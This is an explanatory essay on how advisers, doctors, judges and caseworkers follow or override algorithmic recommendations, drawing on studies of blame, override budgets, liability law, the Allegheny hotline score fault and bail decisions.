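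According to internal records obtained by ProPublica, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Doctors signed off the refusals in batches, so the average doesn't show how long they looked at any one claim. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off fifty took ten seconds.

Nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so it hardly matters whether the doctors had the authority to disagree or how good their judgement was. The other pressures give advisers reasons not to disagree, but working at this speed leaves them no time to form an opinion.

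Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not artificial intelligence, and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, though patients may still get an unexpected bill. The cost argument has some merit, since a full medical review could easily cost more than a cheap blood test. But if that is why doctors don't read the claims, their signatures add very little, and the company could say openly that the software decides.

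In 2023, patients brought a class action in California, arguing among other things that their plans promised them a decision by a medical director. A federal court dismissed part of the case in March 2025 and let the rest proceed. As in the nH Predict case, the court ruled on whether the claims were legally adequate, so the 1.2-second figure still rests on a press report based on company documents.

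### A limited number of overrides

Some pressures apply to a whole month's work more than to a single case. If Marta's manager tolerates about five overrides a month, an adviser who has made four by the tenth will hesitate to make a fifth. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Budgeting Discretion*.

The model is set in a service for homeless people. In each round, two households need a place and only one can have it. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. A caseworker can override the rule if the other household would benefit more, but has only a fixed number of overrides for the whole period. An override in this model departs from a policy and doesn't necessarily correct an error.

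The caseworker knows how much an override would gain in the current round, but not what later rounds will bring. The best strategy is to override only if

gain now ≥ V(*t* − 1, *k*) − V(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *t* is the number of rounds left, including this one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining rounds. The right-hand side is what the caseworker would lose later by having one override fewer.

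Suppose, for example, that an override would save half of all clients no time, a quarter of them 2 weeks of unemployment, and the remaining quarter 10 weeks. The average saving is 3 weeks, so an adviser with one override left and two clients to see should use it on the first client only if it would save at least 3 weeks. If it would save 2, the best strategy is to accept a recommendation that the adviser knows is wrong. With three clients to see, the threshold for the first client rises to 4.75 weeks, because a 10-week case is more likely to turn up later.

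This could also explain why some counsellors in the Polish survey usually let doubtful profiles stand. They may have been saving their manager's goodwill for clients who needed it more, but the survey didn't ask about this.

Pokharel and colleagues' main mathematical result, proved for a broad class of distributions, is that how often the adviser overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. If every gain in the example were ten times as large, the threshold would also be ten times as large, and the adviser would override in exactly the same cases. The adviser should wait when a few cases matter far more than the rest, but it makes sense to override early when the gains are all fairly similar. Two offices could therefore have the same override rate even though the overrides in one prevent ten times as much harm.

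The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They received no automated recommendations. The researchers reconstructed a default rule afterwards by fitting a simple decision tree to the placements, and counted every departure from it as an override. Some of these overrides may be cases that the tree got wrong.

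Caseworkers' overrides varied with the space available in transitional housing. After a week in which about four more households than usual had left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would override the rule to send someone to a shelter instead of transitional housing were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite override were 10% higher, though this result is statistically weak. Overrides were also more common on Mondays than on other weekdays, and more common in October, when the US government's financial year begins, than in November or December.

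The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that caseworkers are more generous when places are available. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Monday's clients may differ from others because some have waited over the weekend. The records also don't show that any caseworker had a fixed number of overrides. For now, the model is more useful as a warning that, under a monthly quota, Marta's category could depend on how many overrides her adviser had already used on other people.

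### Why an organisation might limit overrides

Organisations have some good reasons not to make overrides too easy, and one is equal treatment. Before 2014, Polish law gave priority to groups that together covered about 90% of unemployed people, so in practice staff chose whom to help. Critics said this was arbitrary, varied by area and favoured clients who were easy to find jobs for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the ministry presented profiling as a way to apply uniform criteria and reduce subjective error. If a payroll clerk in the next town has the same age and history as Marta, it is hard to justify giving only one of them a course because their advisers have different temperaments.

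Cost is another reason organisations discourage disagreement. When a course has twenty places, an adviser who moves one client onto it keeps somebody else off, probably someone the adviser has never met, and the organisation has to consider both people. In Poland, however, cost shaped the profiles themselves. The ministry originally set the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that its designers had fitted it to such prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis. The researchers also learned unofficially that profiling was a way of coping with too few staff and too little money. A counsellor could have been right that someone in profile III would benefit from training and still have been asking for a place the budget didn't cover.

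Limits on overrides can also control favouritism, including the selective adherence described earlier. Requiring a written justification has an advantage over a free choice with no record, because a supervisor can compare justifications across clients. A cap on the number of overrides is much cruder, because it stops an adviser whose client has a genuine job offer as readily as one doing a friend a favour.

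The Polish controls made open overrides rare. But counsellors still decided how to ask the questions and which answers to tick, and they didn't have to justify those choices. Some read the questions aloud as written, while others explained them in everyday language. Two jobseekers with the same history could get different profiles if one counsellor explained the question about improving their chances and the other did not.

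## Who is blamed when an adviser follows or rejects the system

An adviser who is thinking of overriding Marta's "low" rating may also worry about being blamed, since wrongly overriding the system is more likely to get the adviser into trouble than wrongly following it. Suppose the adviser changes the rating to "medium" and Marta is still out of work a year later. The file then shows that an employee went against the system and took a struggling client off a retraining course. If the adviser accepts "low" and Marta finds a job in two months, the job centre has wasted a place on the course, but Marta has no reason to complain and the adviser did what the system proposed.

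### When an override is worth the risk

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the adviser's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *A* the personal cost to the adviser of a mistaken override, *B* the personal cost of following wrong advice, and *e* the effort of overriding. On average, accepting costs the adviser *pB*, and overriding costs *e* + (1 − *p*)*A*. An adviser who considers only these costs will override only if

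*p* > (*A* + *e*)/(*A* + *B*)

If either mistake carries a penalty of 5 for the adviser and overriding takes 1 unit of effort, the adviser has to be more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong to override it. If the penalty is 9 for a mistaken override and 1 for following wrong advice, and overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 90%. Adding 1 unit of effort to the second case raises the threshold to 100%, so the adviser never overrides, even after seeing Marta's job offer.

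That last result doesn't require a harsh penalty for mistaken overrides. The threshold reaches 100% whenever the effort of overriding is at least as bad for the adviser as the consequences of following wrong advice. A manager who promises not to punish honest mistakes lowers *A*, but an adviser who never gets into trouble for accepting wrong recommendations still has no selfish reason to type a justification.

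*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses a fuller version of this problem. In its model, the organisation and the decision-maker care equally about the harm each error does, but the decision-maker suffers an extra penalty for an error made against the recommendation. Suppose both errors do 5 units of harm and the penalty adds another 5 to a mistaken override. The organisation would want an override whenever the adviser is more than 50% sure the recommendation is wrong, but the adviser waits until they are 67% sure. An adviser whose confidence is between those figures follows the recommendation despite knowing something useful about the client.

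One remedy McLaughlin and Spiess propose is for the system to make no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. The adviser then knows that the case is borderline and has no recommendation to be blamed for contradicting. But if the system would otherwise have shown a risk score, the adviser loses the information in that score.

The simple model leaves out a lot. Many advisers would change Marta's category because they think it is their duty, and accept the manager's reaction. Nobody knows *p* to the nearest ten points. The model also treats *A* as fixed, but an adviser who has filed a copy of the offer letter can defend a mistaken override much more easily than one who acted on a hunch. Good evidence therefore makes the adviser surer and reduces the blame if the override is wrong.

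### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree

The best evidence on how outsiders assign blame comes from medicine. Some legal scholars warned that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI system would face more lawsuits, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021).

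Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

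Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| AI advice and the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
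| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the German doctors' rating for an accepted high dose as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Doctors who gave the same dose scored lower when they had gone against the AI's advice. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the system had recommended it and 4.55 if the system had recommended the high dose, a difference of 1.22 points. Giving the high dose against advice also lowered the score by 1.22 points.

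Participants therefore judged a doctor who followed harmful advice more kindly than one who rejected advice that might have prevented the harm. In the model's terms, they set *A* above *B*. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care didn't protect a doctor, contrary to what the legal scholars had feared.

Tacconelli and colleagues regard their American results as a successful replication, and the four decisions do rank in the same order. But the penalty for going against the system fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. Differences in how the researchers recruited, screened and questioned people could explain some of that. Still, these figures do not support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as such systems became common.

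The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall and rated an accepted high dose as highly as an accepted standard one. But the sample included only 248 doctors, all from four university hospitals, and few probably had as much courtroom experience as a court expert.

Ratings of reasonableness also differ from verdicts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants gave verdicts. More than 1,300 ordinary people read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI system had also missed the problem or that it had found it.

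In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleeding. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with the AI therefore increased support for the patient about three times as much as agreeing with it reduced that support.

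Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. Among those told that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. The effect presumably depends on the error rate. If a job centre told an inquiry that its tool was right 95% of the time, that would do little to help an adviser who had overridden it.

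A radiologist deciding whether to dismiss an alarm has to weigh the consequences of both possible errors, and the threshold model uses both. The experiment shows what happens to a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an alarm, but not to one who follows a false alarm and withholds a treatment that the patient needed.

### A first opinion as a defence

The radiologist's workflow also affects how people assign blame. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the missed brain bleed, which the AI had again flagged correctly. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. After the single reading, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) after the double reading.

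This difference is large, even though the step did not help the patient. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, making a first judgement did little to stop people being misled, so recording one may protect the adviser more than the client.

That could still be useful. If Marta's adviser writes down "medium" before opening the recommendation, a later override looks like a considered judgement that the adviser kept after seeing it. The adviser may then be more willing to act on the job offer. But reduced blame isn't evidence that the decisions have improved. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a double reading also helps a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

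None of these participants heard expert witnesses argue or discussed the case with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. Their opinions may also soon be outdated. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein observes that perceptions of AI and of human liability are changing along with the technology.

The blame doctors expect may influence them as much as what a jury would actually do. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews in which doctors worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI recommendation. One psychiatrist also assumed that a doctor who simply trusted the machine would be at fault if the patient died. A doctor with both beliefs expects to be blamed whether they follow the recommendation or reject it,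 which raises both *A* and *B*. Under the model, that would make effort matter less but leave the doctor no more inclined to follow than to reject.

### Following the recommendation as cover

A change in Kentucky's bail law provides a test outside the laboratory. Before June 2011, court officers could tell a judge over the phone whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The risk calculation stayed the same, so for judges who already used the ratings, the main change was that the ratings now came with advice.

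*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates the effect of that advice using about 131,000 cases. Lenient decisions rose by roughly 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, so some of that increase might have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself, for cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

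Saving effort is unlikely to explain much of this, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the state had recommended release.

But she didn't measure blame. Judges may have changed their decisions because they thought the legislature had the right to set policy, or because a recommendation is more persuasive than a rating. Still, the result fits the indifference of the admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues, who were given scores without a proposed decision.

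*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. The election may explain the change, since the defendants presumably hadn't become more dangerous for those few weeks. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so there is little sign that following the recommendations more often made the public safer.

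Following a recommendation can protect people from blame, whichever decision it favours. Kentucky's judges became more lenient, while the judges facing elections became harsher. Marta's adviser would have a reason to choose "low" today and "high prospects" for the next client, whatever the adviser thought of either.

### Blame without a recommendation

A system can also influence advisers through blame even if it makes no recommendation. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed an experiment at the employment service in Fribourg, Switzerland. An algorithm predicted how many days each new jobseeker would remain unemployed, and the service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people predicted to be unemployed for a long time.

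Caseworkers first recorded their own forecast. The software then showed them the algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The main analysis covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

The caseworkers did roughly the opposite of what the service wanted. When they saw a short prediction, they became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. Those jobseekers also found work faster than similar people whose caseworkers hadn't seen the prediction, and did not appear to earn less later. Jobseekers with long predictions, whom the service had meant to help, got no comparable increase in attention.

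Caseworkers favoured people expected to find work quickly only when they saw the algorithm's prediction. Without it, they didn't arrange more early meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This suggests that they weren't simply choosing easy clients, as the Polish staff did when they picked the most promising people for programmes.

Arni and Körtner explain this as caseworkers trying to avoid blame. Swiss supervisors monitor how long people remain unemployed and discuss the results with caseworkers. Without a prediction, a caseworker can attribute long unemployment to a difficult case. That excuse is weaker if the algorithm predicted 80 days and the person is still unemployed after 200.

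In their model, a supervisor expects each case to finish within a limit based on the prediction. To stay within it, a caseworker must reduce the expected duration by at least

1 − (limit ÷ duration the caseworker expects without extra effort)

Suppose the limit equals the prediction, and the caseworker expects a jobseeker to need 100 days. If the prediction is 80 days, the caseworker has to shorten the search by 20%, while a prediction of 200 days requires no extra effort. If the prediction is 80 days but the caseworker expects 300, the required reduction is 73%, which probably seems hopeless. Effort should therefore increase most when the prediction and the caseworker's own estimate are both fairly short, and in the experiment it did.

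The explanation fits well, but it depends on Arni and Körtner's assumption that supervisors saw the predictions. They also didn't measure whether caseworkers feared blame. Caseworkers might instead have read a prediction of short unemployment as a sign that a little extra help would be enough. The algorithm also predicted poorly. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own forecasts, so much of the additional help was based on predictions that were close to noise.

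If Arni and Körtner are right, a "low" rating may harm Marta even when it is correct. It gives her adviser an excuse in advance, since nobody will be surprised if she is still unemployed next year. Changing the rating to "medium" would remove that excuse and hold the adviser to a standard they chose themselves. An adviser could therefore avoid a justified override because it would raise expectations for the following months.

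### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest person can be blamed even when they had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its owners.

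One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and received much of the early blame. Elish makes a similar argument about Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. These cases show that operators can be blamed in this way, but they don't establish how often it happens.

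The adviser's position has the same features. Other people chose the model, the data, the seven-minute appointment and the wording on the screen, but the adviser's name is on the decision. If the adviser accepts a wrong "low", the job centre can tell Marta that a trained employee made the final decision.

This can be true even when following the system is also a defence. The adviser can tell a supervisor "I followed the recommendation" while the job centre tells Marta "your adviser decided". The radiology experiment suggests that the defence is limited. Agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist a little, but half the participants still sided with the patient. None of the mock-juror results show whether people would have moved some of the blame to the hospital or the software company, or how much of it properly belonged to somebody else, because participants had only the doctor to judge.

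Reviewers may see their own part differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six actions each time, but for some participants the software disabled all except four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

Afterwards, people who had been left with one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to causing it. There was no detectable difference between having two, four or six actions. However, the people left with one action had made the most accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies, where the software had always left the right action available.

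The participants were novices in a simulation, reporting their feelings about a crash that harmed nobody. Even so, the result suggests that one real alternative may be enough for people to feel that a decision is theirs. An alternative they can't really use could combine the worst effects of both arrangements. Everyone in the experiment was allowed to reject all the actions offered, but they rarely did, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. If a manager has forbidden Marta's adviser to press "medium", the software log will still show that the option was available.

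### Who is liable, by setting

No general legal rule decides who is liable when an adviser and a system get a decision wrong. In medicine, Tacconelli and colleagues explain, both American and German patients normally have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty, breached it and thereby caused the injury. American juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely on the expert they appoint. In both countries, the test has moved from what doctors customarily do towards what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. An AI recommendation is one of those circumstances, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the doctor was careful enough in following or rejecting it.

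EU investment law is clearer about who is responsible. Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which has applied since January 2018, an investment firm must assess whether its advice suits the client, and using an automated or semi-automated system doesn't reduce that responsibility. The European Securities and Markets Authority repeated this for AI tools in a 2024 statement. An investor who receives unsuitable advice can therefore hold the firm responsible whether an employee accepted or changed the software's suggestion.

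Such a firm has good reason to want both kinds of error caught. But if it disciplines employees only for overrides that go wrong, their threshold for overriding the system will be far higher than is good for the firm. The rule puts responsibility to the client in the right place, but it can't control how the firm divides blame among its staff.

Public employees often have similar legal protection. In Germany, Article 34 of the constitution generally makes the state liable for an official's breach of duty, and the state can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. An adviser there has more to fear from a supervisor than from Marta's lawyer, and so has good reason to pay more attention to the job centre's own rules.

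Lending is different because overrides can create legal risk even when each looks reasonable. For example, a bank's employees might approve white applicants who score just below the cut-off but reject black applicants with the same scores. The warning signs in the fair-lending procedures that American bank examiners adopted in 2009 include a high rate of overrides, vague guidance on making them and poor records of the reasons. Since 2025, US regulators have pulled back from policing neutral rules that happen to disadvantage one group. Unequal overrides are a more direct problem because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits treating applicants differently on grounds such as race.

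A loan officer facing such checks has a higher *A* and a higher *e* than one whose overrides nobody examines. Some of that increase is useful. If the bank examined accepted recommendations as well as overrides, it would at least avoid teaching staff that agreeing with the system is always safe.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may move some of the cost to the companies that make the software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm caused by defects, even if the injured person can't prove negligence. If a doctor contributes to a patient's injury by missing the defect, that does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. This rule works against a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes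 the blame for a system's failure, although national law may let the manufacturer recover a share from the doctor afterwards.

The directive will do little for Marta. It covers death, injury, property damage and destroyed data, but not losing a place on a course or being refused a loan by itself. Tools already on the market generally stay under the old rules unless someone modifies them substantially.

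In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation when someone was at fault. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and has since done so. The withdrawal has less effect on reviewed decisions because the proposal's preamble excluded cases where a system only gave advice and a person then made the harmful decision, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than any other human error. Even under the directive, Marta would have had to show what her adviser did wrong.

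## What happens to accuracy and fairness when advisers override

Suppose Marta's job centre removed every pressure to agree with the system, so that advisers could change a category with one click and managers treated a wrong "low" and a wrong "medium" alike. Advisers would probably override the system more often, but their decisions might get worse, because they could add new errors as well as correct the system's.

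### How many mistaken overrides cancel out the corrections

For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of review on accuracy depends on three rates. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that advisers override, and *m* the share of right recommendations that they override. Review improves accuracy only if

*r* × *c* > (1 − *r*) × *m*

The left side is the share of all cases in which advisers correct an error, and the right side is the share in which they introduce one. In the table, the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and advisers catch 30% of those errors.

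| | No overrides | *m* = 2% | *m* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective overrides | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 18 | 45 |
| Override rate | 0% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 91.2% | 88.5% |

The advisers in the last two columns are equally good at catching errors, but one group improves the decisions and the other makes them worse. They break even if they override 3.3% of the right recommendations. This rate is so low because the system makes 900 right recommendations and only 100 wrong ones. To improve accuracy with this system, advisers have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the system is right 95% of the time, as the OECD reports for the Estonian tool, they have to be more than nineteen times as likely. Advisers who are only somewhat better than chance at spotting errors will therefore make a good system's decisions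 less accurate.

More than half of all overrides have to be right for overriding to improve accuracy. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, more than two-thirds were wrong.

Overriding very rarely can't do much good either. If 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and advisers override 0.6% of the 1,000, they change six decisions. Even if every override is right, they correct only 6% of the errors, and accuracy rises from 90% to 90.6%. Polish counsellors overrode about 0.6% of profiles in the first six months, although some also changed results by choosing different answers.

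The condition counts every error equally, but an organisation may consider some errors worse than others. If correcting an error did twice as much good as a mistaken override did harm, the 30 corrections in the last column would outweigh the 45 mistakes. With three or more categories, *c* should include only overrides that result in the right category, since replacing one wrong category with another doesn't change accuracy.

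### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Organisations rarely know *c* and *m*, because they don't know which recommendations were wrong. After a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers knew which scores were wrong and could study how staff had responded to them.

Staff at the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The tool predicts each involved child's risk of removal from home and risk of another call, and the screen shows the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen displays a "mandatory" flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

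The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of some facts about families. The tool could therefore score a parent with several earlier cases as if there had been none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) treated the fault as a natural experiment, because researchers could not ethically introduce such errors on purpose. The paper compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown, and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong.

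In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 10,946 calls in more detail. The score on the screen was too low for 53% of the calls, too high for 24% and exactly right for 22%. Most of the errors were small, but the screen showed no flag for more than two-thirds of the calls that should have had one.

When the screen showed a score that was too low, the odds that staff investigated the call were about 70% higher than for calls with the same true score and a correct display. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have dismissed more of these calls. They also investigated calls that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because they were more likely to end with the county offering services to the family or reopening an old case.

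The fault did not affect families at random, which makes these figures harder to interpret. A false zero makes no difference to a family with no record, so the errors presumably fell mostly on families with a history, whose children may have been in more danger than the true score suggested. The 70% therefore does not measure how well staff detect errors. But if staff were responding to that danger, they must have learned of it from something other than the displayed score.

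They had two such sources, the call they had heard and the county records they could open, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also done the job before the tool was introduced and knew how to read those records. Marta's adviser would be in a similar position with her payslips and direct access to the employment register.

The tool gave no explanation of its scores. Fogliato and colleagues think an explanation, such as a list of factors, might have exposed the false zeros, but staff might also have trusted it and left the records unopened.

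Staff coped less well with flags that appeared by mistake. They seemed more likely to investigate these calls than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. Only 41 calls had mistaken flags, too few to be confident in this pattern. If it is real, the need for a supervisor's approval could explain it just as well as automation bias.

Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of Maryland cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommended sentence was too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Hotline staff seem to have been better at noticing when a recommendation understated the risk.

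Staff probably did better with the tool than they had done alone. After they began using it, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened an old case rose from 11% to 16%. Both figures reflect the county's decisions, which are only a rough guide to whether a child was in danger.

### Racial and economic gaps

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated which calls the county would have investigated if it had relied only on the tool's displayed scores and kept the number of investigations the same. The table gives the share of calls in each group that led to an investigation.

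| Calls about | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| *Gap in points* | *9* | *9* | *15* |
| Children in poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other children | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| *Gap in points* | *5* | *1* | *11* |

Staff using the tool produced much smaller gaps than the tool would have produced alone. Lee and colleagues describe a separate study of the same hotline, by Cheng and colleagues, that also found a racial gap of 9% for staff, compared with 20% for the tool alone.

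The gap narrowed because staff gave weight to factors other than the score, so differences in scores between the groups had less effect on their decisions. Exceptions for Black families do not explain the change, since staff responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. If the records overstate the danger to Black children because the authorities have watched their families more closely, staff were right to discount the scores. If the scores were accurate, staff may have missed children who needed help. The study can't show which is true. It also found that, at the same score, staff were more likely to investigate a call about a Black child, both before and after the tool was introduced. That could reflect bias or something in the calls that the data don't capture.

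In Kentucky, overrides seem to have widened a racial gap. According to earlier work by Albright, which Fogliato and colleagues cite, judges overrode the state's recommendations of release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges also followed the recommendations more closely in counties with a larger white population, so Black defendants were more likely to face judges who departed from them.

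The results in the two places may differ because people used their discretion for different purposes. Hotline staff had the caller's account and a fuller history of the family. These studies don't show that Kentucky's judges had comparable information about the defendants they treated more harshly.

### What the tools changed in court

Kentucky's reform also had less effect overall than its supporters had hoped. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no impact on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Both findings can be true, since the early rise may have faded and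 some of the people released without bail might have paid it and gone home anyway.

The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The average effect can therefore be near zero even if some judges nearly always complied and others hardly ever did.

The cleanest estimate of what a tool adds comes from the randomised trial mentioned earlier, which tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score based on nine factors. The score had little overall effect on judges' decisions and little effect on what defendants did afterwards.

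This trial compared judges with and without the tool. A judge who ignores a good tool and one who correctly rejects a bad one would both produce a result near zero. A job centre that wants to know whether its advisers' overrides help needs to compare decisions made by advisers using the tool with the tool's decisions alone.

There is room for judges to improve on these tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of predictive power, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who will go on to offend and one who will not, such a tool gives the first a higher score about two times in three.

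### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether judges improve on a tool, researchers have to know what would have happened under the decision the judge rejected, and usually they can't. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime in the city, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Banks have the same problem with applicants they refuse, who never get the chance to repay a loan.

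Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 120, or 15%, get into trouble. An algorithm would also have released 800, but it would have replaced 150 of the judge's choices with 150 people the judge detained. Court records show that 30 of the judge's 150 got into trouble. There are no such records for the algorithm's 150, because the judge detained them. If none of them had got into trouble, the algorithm's rate would have been 11.3%, and if all of them had, it would have been 30%. The court's data therefore can't show whether the judge's overrides succeeded or failed.

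Job centres can find out whether Marta gets a job, whatever her category, but the category affects the result. If she takes the retraining course and finds work in four months, the "low" category may have been wrong, or the course may have worked. An organisation can avoid this problem by planting test cases with known answers, but for real clients it has to estimate the outcomes it can't observe.

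### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes in bail cases. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report, and the hearing rarely lasted five minutes. The report scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. It also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges or a note that the defendant was homeless. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

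Which judge a defendant got depended on who was working that shift, so it was close to random. Some judges released nearly everyone who scored below a certain level, so their records showed how people detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to a judge who released everybody. They repeated this at different scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done.

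Each judge was compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. This matters because a judge may override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people, which is a difference in policy and isn't evidence of how well they predict who will offend.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested before their case ended was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random.

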